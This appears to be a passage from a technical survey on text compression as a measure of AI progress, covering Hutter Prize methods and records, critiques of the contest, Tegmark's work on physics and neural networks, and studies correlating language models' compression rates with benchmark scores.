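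A mixer learns how much weight to give each model. In this family of programs, it converts each model's probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies each by that model's weight, adds the results and converts the sum back into a probability. Once the real bit is known, the mixer changes each weight by the product of a small constant, the mixer's error and that model's log odds. Here is one step with two models and a constant of 0.1, which is large but makes the changes easy to see.

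| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Log odds | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight afterwards if the bit is 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weight afterwards if the bit is 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The weighted sum is 1.30, which converts to a probability of 0.79 that the next bit is 1. If the bit is 1, encoding it takes 0.35 bits, and both models gain a little weight. If the bit is 0, encoding it takes 2.2 bits, and model A loses about a third of its weight because it had given a high probability to a 1. The decompressor makes the same adjustments as it decodes each bit, so the archive doesn't need to include the weights. A mixer can also keep separate weights for different situations, which lets it give more weight to one model inside a web link and to another in the middle of a sentence.

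Before any of this, the program simplifies Wikipedia's markup and replaces common words with short codes from a dictionary of 44,515 words. It also reorders the articles to put similar ones together. When one article about a French town follows another, the models have just processed the relevant names and phrases. To find a good order, Orav and Knoll used a commercial neural network to turn each article into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its subject, reduced each list to a single number, and sorted the articles by that number. They then moved some types of pages, such as those about images, to the end by hand. The submission includes only the resulting order, so the neural network doesn't count toward its size.

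For the 2024 record, Orav and Knoll also added some grammar to their program. It reduces words to their stems and recognizes types such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions. It keeps several versions of the recent text, some without these small words, so after "the capital of the", one model can predict from "capital" alone. Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with a large part of the improvement.

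The compressor takes up 441,463 bytes and the archive 110,351,665. Decompression took 65 hours on Orav and Knoll's machine, against a limit of 68. To stay within the memory limit, the program keeps part of its working data on disk, and they warn that the volume of writes can shorten the drive's life.

Much of this is clever engineering for one file on one kind of computer, and the rules allow entrants to tune their programs to enwik9. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) sorts the winners' tricks into acceptable and "ugly" ones, and counts reordering the data and relying heavily on many different predictors as ugly. He points out that nobody knows whether the winning programs succeed by learning grammar, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting. About a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and markup.

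Hutter accepts that the top programs may be somewhat tuned, but he expected the major progress to come from programs that learn grammar from the data rather than from rules written by programmers. The gain from hand-written word types goes against that expectation. The history of cmix, which Knoll has developed since 2014, also casts doubt on it. In 2021 Knoll added article reordering and other ideas from the prize entries. Version 19 compressed enwik9 to a file 4.2 million bytes (3.7%) smaller than version 18 did, but saved only 345 bytes on enwik8. A program that had become better at understanding English should have improved noticeably on both.

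### Results without the limits

The prize has a sister contest with no prize money and no limits on time, memory or hardware. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they make enwik9. It counts the size of the archive and the decompressor but not the compressor, so it lists fx2-cmix at 110.35 million bytes.

| Program | Date | Size in millions of bytes | Method | Time to compress |
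|---|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | September 2026 | 105.39 | Neural network, two data-center GPUs | About a week |
| nncp 3.2 | October 2023 | 107.26 | Neural network, one home GPU | 67 hours |
| cmix 21 | September 2024 | 108.24 | Context mixing, 31 GB of memory | 173 hours |
| fx2-cmix | September 2024 | 110.35 | Context mixing within the prize's limits | About 64 hours |

The programmer Fabrice Bellard wrote nncp, which predicts with a single Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The program uses prequential coding, so the network starts untrained. Between May 2019 and October 2023, Bellard reduced the total by 3.5% a year, partly by replacing an older kind of network with a Transformer. cmix improved by 1.7% a year over its ten years of releases.

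In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) describes a larger Transformer with 163 million parameters. Stored in the usual way, these would take up over 300 MB, about three times the size of the finished archive. He trained a much smaller network in advance, compressed it to 4.33 MB, and used copies of its two layers to initialize the large network's twelve. The large network then learns the rest from the file, as nncp's does.

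Tufazip ranked second when He submitted it on 7 September 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that a dozen programs could beat it by 21 November. All of them were hybrids of a neural network and other methods. So the unrestricted record was improving much faster in late 2026 than the prize record.

Still, the sizes in the table are surprisingly close together. With a week on two of the most powerful GPUs available, tufazip beats fx2-cmix by only 4.5%. Lifting the hardware limits doesn't improve compression much while the file stays at a gigabyte and the model's size counts toward the total.

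### Whether exact copying measures the wrong thing

People remember the point of an article and not its exact wording, so one common objection is that most of the work a lossless compressor does is wasted on detail. Suppose a writer is equally likely to put "near the river" or "close to the river". Recording the choice takes one bit, and knowing more about rivers doesn't reduce that.

Hutter replies that any lossy compressor can become lossless by adding a list of corrections, which adds about the same amount to every contestant's file size. He also argues that details that look like noise may have a pattern. People who type on German keyboards sometimes swap *y* and *z*, probably more often in some kinds of articles than in others. A compressor that detected this pattern would have learned something about the people who wrote the articles.

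These replies show that lossless compression can rank programs fairly, but they don't show that percentages of the total size mean much. Hutter estimates from Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter that people might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 MB. If that were the smallest possible size, the part of the file that better prediction could remove would have fallen from 41.7 MB in 2019 to 35.8 MB in 2024, or 2.9% a year. That is almost three times the rate for the total size. If the smallest possible size were larger, the rate would be higher still.

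Fraser raises a related problem, that the code needed for deep understanding may add more bytes than it saves. Code that followed the structure of an argument over several paragraphs would make the program larger, and it might not shorten the compressed encyclopedia by as much. This objection is harder to answer, because the contest is meant to reward understanding, and in this case a program that understood more would score worse.

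### Too little data for large networks

Saving 0.01 bits per byte on a gigabyte of text makes the compressed text 1.25 MB smaller. The combined size of the model and compressed text therefore falls only if the new model is less than 1.25 MB larger than the one it replaces. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern calculates that, at the same saving per byte, a model a terabyte larger would need about 800 terabytes of text to break even. Useful language models, such as the Llama 2 model that Delétang and colleagues tested, are therefore far too large to win. Llama 2 had also almost certainly seen Wikipedia in training.

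Hutter answers that large networks can use prequential coding, as nncp does. That removes the need to send the parameters but doesn't fix the shortage of data. Someone who already knows that Paris is the capital of France can predict "Paris" the first time the fact comes up. A network that learns only from the file needs the full number of bits to encode the first mention and saves bits only on later ones, so it saves nothing by learning the many facts that enwik9 mentions only once.

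Contestants have asked Hutter to let every program use a standard store of background knowledge without counting its size. He refused because he thinks Wikipedia contains enough knowledge for a short program to build such a store. He adds that if this proved impossible, it would show that enwik9 is not a representative sample of human knowledge and that the contest should use larger sources. The success of models trained on far more text suggests that the contest should make this change.

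He has a better defense of the hardware limits. If half of 10,000 potential entrants had to spend €100 each on memory, they would together spend as much as the whole prize fund. He also argues that a good algorithm should work well with limited computing resources, and says he would be "thrilled" to see one that excelled at AI tasks when given 1,000 times more.

Transformers are the clearest case of a method that excels with vastly more resources, and the prize did not help anyone find them. They are still too slow to qualify on enwik9, so a contest meant to identify promising algorithms has excluded the most successful one of its time. One Transformer running on a GPU predicts better than hundreds of carefully designed models combined by a mixer, but the hundreds of models win on a single processor core. Which method looks more promising therefore depends on the available computing power,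 whereas Hutter's defense assumes that it mostly does not depend on this.

### Gwern's replacement

Gwern considers the theory behind the prize sound but the contest irrelevant to modern AI. He finds almost no influence on mainstream research after 20 years, and suggests that the prize's most lasting contribution may be the two files, which other researchers use as convenient test data. This seems right, although ideas have spread among compression programs. For example, Knoll's jax-compress, released in March 2026, uses the article order from fx2-cmix.

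He proposes to stop counting model size in the score and instead prevent cheating by testing on text that does not exist yet, which no model can have memorized. Entrants could train models of any size on the current Wikipedia. The organizers would then freeze the entries and measure how well each one predicts the edits that people make over the following month, with a fixed amount of computing for each entry. Predicting edits would also take some knowledge of the world, since it involves guessing which facts will go out of date.

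Gwern would also give every entrant the current champion's predictions and reward only improvements on them. If the champion gives the right word a probability of 1/4, that word takes 2 bits to encode. An entrant who copies the champion also needs 2 bits and scores nothing, while one who raises the probability to 1/2 needs 1 bit and scores 1. Entrants would not have to spend money reproducing the champion's performance.

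This would be a much better test of current models, but it could favor the richest entrants. Hutter wanted a contest that they would not automatically win, and Gwern's limit applies to the computing used for prediction, not for training. Gwern replies that a bigger model gains nothing by reproducing the champion's answers. But it could still win by correcting more of the champion's mistakes, and the companies with the most money would be best placed to build it.

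The new contest would also lack a fixed file, which would make scores from different months hard to compare. Some months bring more surprising news than others, so a higher score in one month might only mean that the edits were easier to predict. The organizers could correct for this by running past winning programs on each new batch of edits. Otherwise, the contest would rank the current entries without measuring how fast the field was improving.

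### What one percent a year can show

The record measures how much better people have become at compressing one gigabyte on an ordinary computer, with no outside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) relied on far more text, parameters and computing power than earlier models. The prize holds all of these nearly constant, so its record could hardly have reflected the progress that came from increasing them. Anyone who in 2019 had used the record to forecast AI progress would have expected very little.

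The rate also depends on who enters. Hutter has paid out €37,895 in 18 years, less than many programmers earn in one, and only five people have won. Since he makes no award for an improvement of less than 1%, the yearly rate mostly reflects how often someone beats the record by at least that much. Hutter expected improvements of at most about 1% a year for 20 years and has been right so far, but he based that on past records, not on a theory of how AI improves.

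The size of the compressed file also doesn't correspond to a level of intelligence. If the record shrank by 1% a year, it would reach Hutter's 75 MB in about 2063, but that date isn't an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. The record is already 0.89 bits per character, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Shannon found for a human reader, yet no one thinks that fx2-cmix understands English as well as a person does. Enwik9 is also easier to predict than the prose Shannon used, because it contains repetitive markup.

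The prize's record offers some evidence on Yudkowsky's claim, made against Hanson, that intelligence depends on a few compact insights. If people were close to finding a short program that could learn far more from a gigabyte of text, it should win this contest by a wide margin. Instead, every award since 2007 has gone to an improvement of less than 5%, mostly through many small refinements of earlier programs. This is only weak evidence against a sudden breakthrough in learning from limited data, because few people have looked for one in this contest.

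The Hutter Prize record is hardly evidence against a fast takeoff. In Solomonoff's model, AI speeds up its own progress by making computing cheaper, but the prize limits how much computing each entry may use, so the record leaves out most of that effect. AI could still speed up progress on the prize by writing better compressors, since the rules don't require a person to write them.

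## Tegmark: simple physics, short formulas and units of skill, 2007 to 2024

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has worked on short descriptions of the physical world, whereas the Hutter Prize rewards short descriptions of human-written text. He has argued that the laws of physics compress the world, and that neural networks succeed because the world is simple in particular ways. He and his students have also written software that finds laws by shortening the description of its data. In 2023 he and three colleagues proposed an explanation of why the loss of language models falls so smoothly. This is the part of his work most relevant to forecasting AI progress.

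### Physical laws as compression

A computer can store the history of a solar system as the planets' positions and speeds at one moment, plus the equations of motion and a program that solves them. This takes far less space than recording the position of every planet at every moment. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, makes this point about a computer that stores an entire universe, and calls physical laws "great means of data compression".

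The split between laws and starting conditions resembles minimum description length, with the laws as the model and the starting conditions as the remaining data. Physicists have moved the boundary over time. Ptolemy thought it was a law that planets move in circles. Kepler and Newton showed that the laws also allow very elongated orbits, so physicists came to attribute an orbit's shape to its starting conditions.

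The known laws of physics are short, with 32 adjustable numbers by Tegmark's count, but a full description of the universe's starting conditions is long. The observable universe has about 10<sup>78</sup> particles with mass. Tegmark doubts that any simple algorithm could compress the positions of all the stars to almost nothing, because the leading theory of the early universe implies that the seeds of galaxies were random.

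Tegmark avoids this by proposing a multiverse. A tiny program can print every whole number, but specifying a typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits. Similarly, a short theory could describe a collection of universes, and the missing bits would only identify which one is ours. *Shut up and calculate* (2007), a shorter version of the argument, compares these bits to a telephone number.

Tegmark also claims that the universe is itself a mathematical structure, though the point about compression doesn't depend on this. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) objects that if reality has a completely objective description, it follows only that the universe has a mathematical structure, not that it is one.

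Tegmark also considers giving each universe a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe it, much as Solomonoff did with programs. He concedes that the weights depend on how one encodes structures as bits, and that no encoding is the obvious choice. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score has the same weakness.

### Why small networks are enough

A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades of gray can take 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> forms. Writing out an arbitrary rule for how likely each one is to show a cat would take a list with that many entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with thousands or millions of parameters classify such photographs quite well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that the rules people care about are a tiny fraction of all possible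 rules, and that because of physics, small networks can compute them.

Their analysis uses the quantity −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the data. Physicists treat it as an energy, and it is also the length of the data's ideal code in nats. In physics it tends to be a simple polynomial. Lin and colleagues take the example of a microphone that records air pressure at *n* moments, and count the parameters needed as they add assumptions one at a time.

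| Assumption added | Parameters | For 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Each term multiplies at most two pressures | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Locality: only neighboring moments affect each other directly | 2n | 2,000 |
| Symmetry: the same rule applies at every moment | 3 | 3 |

These assumptions explain why a network can be small. Many layers help because nature tends to be hierarchical, producing complicated things in a series of simpler steps. For example, about ten cosmological numbers determine the pattern of density in the early universe. That pattern shapes the radiation that reaches us, which a satellite records as about 10<sup>12</sup> numbers. A deep network can undo such steps one at a time and discard whatever doesn't bear on the answer.

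Multiplication shows how many neurons depth can save. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed curve to the sum. A small piece of a smooth curve looks like a parabola, and parabolas can be used to multiply because (u + v)<sup>2</sup> − (u − v)<sup>2</sup> = 4uv. Four neurons, with inputs u + v, −u − v, u − v and −u + v, can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. The opposite signs cancel the linear part of the curve.

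To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network first multiplies them in pairs to get 16 products, then multiplies those in pairs, and so on for five rounds. This takes 31 multiplications and 124 neurons. (The paper's general formula, 4n, gives 128, although its text says 160.) A network with a single hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output) can't multiply in rounds, and Lin and colleagues prove that it needs a neuron for every way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number.

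| Numbers to multiply | Neurons in a deep network | Neurons in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 28 | 256 |
| 16 | 60 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 124 | 4,294,967,296 |

The theorem shows that a small network can do the task, but this doesn't mean training will find it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. Baum faced a similar problem with compact programs.

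It is also less clear how far the argument extends to language. Lin and colleagues expect text, drawings and music to be more complex than simple physical systems but much closer to them than to random data. That seems right, but they don't measure the complexity.

### A program that shortens its own theories

Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, made minimizing description length the explicit goal of a learning program. They traced the idea to Solomonoff's theory of prediction and noted its link to Hutter's AIXI. Their program receives only the successive positions of a moving ball and predicts each one from the previous two. The ball moves through a flat world in which different regions have different forces, such as gravity, a spring or a magnetic field.

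The program trains several small networks at once and rewards each for improving where it already predicts best, so each specializes in one region. It then tries to minimize the total description length of its theories and their errors.

To do this, it assigns each number in a theory a length in bits. A whole number *m* takes log<sub>2</sub>(1 + |m|) bits, and a fraction m/n takes log<sub>2</sub>((1 + |m|)n). A decimal takes roughly the number of bits needed to write it to a precision of 2<sup>−32</sup>. If training produces the number 1.4999917, storing it takes about 33 bits, while 3/2 needs only 3. The program switches to 3/2 unless that adds about 30 bits or more to the description of the errors.

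In one region, the trained network boiled down to a grid of eight numbers, such as −0.99999994 and 1.99999999, and two small constants. This theory took 212.7 bits. After the program rounded the eight numbers, the rule for the ball's horizontal position was

x<sub>t+2</sub> = 2x<sub>t+1</sub> − x<sub>t</sub> + 0.010882.

The ball's speed changes by the same amount at every step, as under constant gravity. Describing this rule and the matching one for vertical position took 55.6 bits, about 50 of them for the two remaining constants. The program also found similar rules with other constants elsewhere, and combined them into one general law of uniform gravity.

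The errors took up far more space than the theory and hardly shrank, from 2,524.1 bits to 2,519.6. The total therefore fell by only 6%, even though the program had turned a grid of decimals into a law that a physics student would recognize.

Wu and Tegmark counted a world as solved only if the program found every fraction exactly and every other number to within 0.0001. By that standard, the program solved 92.5% of 40 worlds, and an ordinary network of similar size solved none. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the ordinary network has no step that turns decimals into fractions. But the ordinary network's typical squared error was also almost ten billion times larger than the program's.

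Remembering old theories also helped the program learn new worlds faster. With only 1% of the data, it reached a rough level of accuracy after 35 passes through it, while a copy with no past experience needed 235. The accuracy figures exclude small areas near boundaries, and by the strict standard the program solved none of the harder worlds, which contained a double pendulum.

### From a table of numbers to a formula

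Kepler made about 40 failed attempts over four years before he found that Mars moves in an ellipse. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) automated this kind of search for the formula behind a table of numbers. Trying every string of symbols in order of length could take longer than the age of the universe, so AI Feynman looks for the simplifying properties that Lin and colleagues had described and uses them to break a problem into smaller ones.

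One of its test problems was Newton's law of gravitation. Each row of the table lists nine variables (the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates) and the resulting force. The program solves it in four steps:

1. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, so the program combines the variables into ratios, such as one mass divided by the other. Six variables remain.
2. It trains a neural network on the table, which lets it estimate the force at points that aren't in the data. Adding the same amount to both *y* coordinates doesn't change the estimate, so only their difference matters. The same is true of *z*, which leaves four variables.
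3. The network's estimates also show that the mass ratio simply multiplies everything else. The program splits the problem into one with a single variable and one with three.
4. The first part is just the mass ratio. The second, turned upside down, is (b − 1)<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>2</sup> + h<sup>2</sup>, where *b* is the ratio of the *x* coordinates, and *g* and *h* are the differences in *y* and *z* divided by the first *x* coordinate. Both are polynomials, which the program can fit by solving linear equations.

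Putting the pieces back together gives

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / ((x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>).

The process took about 100 minutes. Eureqa, the best earlier software, did not find the formula in its two hours of computing time.

Description length comes in when the program has to guess. It tries short strings of symbols first, and among those that fit well enough it picks the one with the lowest value of

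log<sub>2</sub> N + λ log<sub>2</sub>(ε/10<sup>−15</sup>),

where *N* is the string's place in the list and ε is its typical error. A true count of bits would set λ to roughly the number of data points, but Udrescu and Tegmark used the square root of that number to favor simpler formulas. With 100 data points, λ is 10, and a formula with a tenth of the error wins unless it is more than ten billion times further down the list.

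| Test set | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder equations from other physics books | 90% | 15% |
| An existing set of mostly arbitrary formulas | 66.7% | 48.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives 68% instead of 71%. The 20 harder equations are the best test, because Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on the first 100. The program did worse on arbitrary formulas that lack the symmetries it looks for, which supports the argument about physics.

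One of the program's two failures on the harder set, a formula from electrostatics, would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe to find by brute force. With a symbol for squaring and different units, it could have found the formula quickly. The choice of language matters little in theory, but a few dozen extra bits can make a formula take too long to find by brute force.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on easy data, generated from known formulas. It still recovered most of the formulas when they added 0.01% noise, but fewer than half at 1%. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) made the method far more robust to noise and had it look for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. Some later systems described in *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (2024) build in knowledge of a particular science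 or keep a scientist involved. Such methods still rely on experts to prepare the data, as *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes, and especially to choose the coordinates, which can be a large part of the discovery.

### Many sudden skills, one smooth curve

A language model's average loss can hide the arrival of a new skill. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a paper that Tegmark co-wrote, turned this into a mathematical model. They assume that

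- a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and either has each one or doesn't;
- it learns the most useful ones first;
- the frequency with which predictions need each skill follows a power law.

More precisely, the *k*th skill matters for a fraction p<sub>k</sub> of predictions, with p<sub>k</sub> proportional to k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. On those predictions, learning the skill lowers the loss from *b* to *a*. A model that has the first *n* skills still has the higher loss wherever it needs one of the others, so its average loss is

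L<sub>n</sub> = a + (b − a) × (p<sub>n+1</sub> + p<sub>n+2</sub> + …).

Replacing the sum with an integral shows that the part in brackets shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−α</sup>. The loss minus *a* therefore follows a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Here is the case where α = 1, *b* = 1 bit and *a* = 0.

| Skills learned | Average loss in bits | Drop due to the latest skill |
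|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.000061 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 |

Every skill arrives all at once, but the hundredth lowers the remaining loss by only about 1%, and the thousandth by 0.1%.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger can learn ten times as many. The amount of data must grow faster than the network, because the network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, and the skills it learns later are rarer. With α = 1, learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much data. Michaud and colleagues name a 2021 model by Hutter as the closest earlier work. In that model, a network learns a feature the first time it appears in the training data.

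They tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s, and a separate set of bits indicated which task to do. The most common task came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of task frequency, and the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly.

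The theory was less accurate about training time. It predicted that the loss would fall as training time to the power −0.29, but the measured power was −0.45, because the network learned rare tasks sooner than expected. Since Michaud and colleagues built the data to satisfy their assumptions, the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

### Does language come in units?

For a more realistic test, Michaud and colleagues used seven language models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Across the six smallest, a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by about 17%, but the largest did not fit this trend.

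If skills arrive suddenly, the loss on a single token should drop suddenly at some model size. On some tokens it did, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many skills at once. This makes the theory hard to refute, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one model of each size.

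Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell as rank to the power −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible. But the method gave about −1.1 on their artificial tasks, where the right answer was −1.4, so the agreement on real text is weak evidence for the theory.

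Later theories drop some of the assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers an account of both smooth scaling and sudden abilities without assuming a power law. A smooth loss curve is consistent with all of these theories, so it can't show whether networks learn individual skills suddenly.

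### What Tegmark says about takeoff

Tegmark discusses takeoff mainly in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which opens with a fictional company whose AI redesigns itself several times in one day and soon surpasses its makers. Tegmark presents this as one possibility, not a forecast. He writes that human-level AI may trigger an intelligence explosion, which could be rapid or take years or decades. He thinks a rapid one would probably lead to a single world power, and a slow one to a balance among several.

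By 2023, Tegmark was emphasizing the possibility of rapid AI progress. In an essay for *Time*, he warned that superintelligence might come soon after human-level AI, and cited a prediction market that put the gap at probably less than a year. He also argued that teaching AI to write code makes it easier for AI to improve itself.

Tegmark bases this on Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, and on the fact that physics allows far more powerful computers than the brain. He does not derive any takeoff speed from compression in the book, the essay, or the papers on physics and neural networks. Wu and Tegmark mention in passing that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away, but that estimate is about when it arrives, not how quickly it advances afterwards.

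Michaud and colleagues come closest to a forecasting method. They suggest that one could estimate how often an ability would help to predict a model's training text, and use that to predict the model size or amount of data at which the ability will appear. Their theory does not cover how quickly developers, or AI systems, will increase either.

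## Do better compressors perform better on tests? 2019 to 2026

Michaud and colleagues assume in their theory that a model's loss falls because the model has become more skilled. Since 2023, several groups have checked this by measuring how well real systems compress data and perform on tests. Systems that compress better mostly score higher, although researchers disagree about whether the relationship is a straight line. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs puzzles for testing machines, had already objected in 2019 that compressing past experience is different from coping with new situations.

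### A text model that compresses photographs and speech

If compression reflects general intelligence, a good compressor of text should also compress other kinds of data well. Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on websites, books and code. They cut a gigabyte of grayscale photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes, then used the model's predictions to compress each piece with arithmetic coding. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

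| Compressor | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| PNG, designed for images | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.0% |
| Chinchilla | 48.0% | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,048% | 14,021% | 14,008% |

Chinchilla compressed photographs and speech better than the formats designed for them. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech.) Its parameters stayed fixed, but its predictions improved as it got further into each piece because it picked up patterns along the way. The small Transformer could not do this, and it more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech.

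The last row counts the model's size, as the Hutter Prize does. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB. For each byte of photographs, it saves about 0.105 bytes more than PNG does, so it would have to compress about 1.3 TB of photographs before the extra savings covered its own size.

Later tests were less favorable. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that earlier work of this kind used 8-bit audio, while CDs use 16-bit. They ran Llama 2 on 12 sets of recordings, and FLAC beat it on 11. On a 16-bit version of the same speech collection, Llama 2 reduced the files to 61% of their size and FLAC to 57%. Long and colleagues also trained a network on audio, which beat FLAC at 16 bits but lost to it on 24-bit music. They suggest that the last few bits of each 24-bit sample are largely noise,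 which understanding would not help to predict.

Li and colleagues got much worse results with images. Llama 2 expanded their news photographs to 182% of the original size, whereas Delétang and colleagues had used the same model to compress their own photographs to 53%. The two sets were about equally hard to compress, since gzip reduced both to between 65% and 71%. The difference may come from how each team fed the bytes to the model. Li and colleagues used special tokens that stand for single bytes, which are presumably rare in ordinary text. If so, the result depends too much on formatting to be strong evidence of general ability.

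A good compressor also does not always make a good predictor in practice. Delétang and colleagues had gzip and Chinchilla continue photographs from the left half of each row, and gzip's continuations were much noisier. They acknowledge that a good compression rate does not guarantee good generated samples. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes their method of turning a compressor into a predictor as heuristic. It proves a formal equivalence between good language models and good compressors, but only for a restricted class of compressors called monotone.

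### Thirty-one models and 12 tests

Compressing speech is a different task from answering questions or writing programs, so Huang and colleagues compared how well 31 public language models compress text with how they score on 12 tests. For each ability tested, they measured compression on a matching collection of recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

| Ability | Text to compress | Number of tests |
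|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mostly Python | 3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4 |

Every model got 1,900 tokens of context. Across all three areas, bits per character and average test scores had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. Predicting a model's average score from its compression alone gave a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, which is small given that rewording a test's instructions can shift a score by 2 points. Models with different designs, from different companies, fell on the same line.

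However, no single compression score predicts performance on every test, because the compressed text has to match the subject of the test. The correlation became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code.

They also left the Qwen models, made by Alibaba, out of the mathematics result. To check whether a model had been trained on a test question, they looked at the 20% of tokens in the question that it predicted worst. If it predicted even those well, it had probably been trained on the question. The Qwen models seemed to have been trained on the practice questions for two mathematics tests and the actual questions for one of them, and they scored higher than their compression predicted. Leaving them out was reasonable, but their results show that a developer can raise test scores without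 improving compression much.

The line also covers a narrow range of models. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained ones because weaker models give noisy results, and they warn that the finding may not apply to models that haven't yet developed the ability being tested. Nor can the line continue indefinitely as models improve, because no score can exceed 100%. On one common-sense test, the models already averaged over 80%, and the correlation was weaker, at −0.88.

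All the models were base models, which had been through pretraining but not post-training. After post-training, a model is no longer a general-purpose compressor of text, but it may be much better at tests. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ in ability. The correlation also doesn't show that compression causes ability, since more computing power and better data could improve both.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison. They ranked seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, by how well they compressed code from 2023. This ranking matched the models' ranking on HumanEval, a programming test, except that two neighboring models swapped places. Compression of scientific papers predicted scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, less accurately. One model ranked fourth on MMLU but last in compression.

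### A line or a curve

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were at fault. Huang and colleagues had used three tests of Python code completion, and some developers add practice questions to pretraining. Base models can also fail for trivial reasons, such as leaving an answer blank.

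Xuyang and colleagues therefore built a broader set of tests that covers writing, repairing and explaining code, and predicting what it will do, in several programming languages. They measured compression on 17 million characters of code from projects created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended. They also briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples to teach the answer format without adding new knowledge. After this training, the number of answers one model left blank on a Python test fell from 136 to 1.

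With these changes, the correlation returned (−0.956), but it was now between bits per character and the *logarithm* of the score. This means that equal drops in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Here is how the two patterns differ, with made-up numbers.

| Bits per character | Score if each drop adds 10 points | Score if each drop multiplies it by 1.5 |
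|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.45 | 50 | 67.5 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 101 |

In the first three rows, the patterns differ by at most 5 points, which would be hard to see in noisy data. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was a short stretch of a curve like this. If they are right, a steady fall in loss would produce faster and faster gains in test scores, at least for a while. The last row shows that the curve must also break down eventually.

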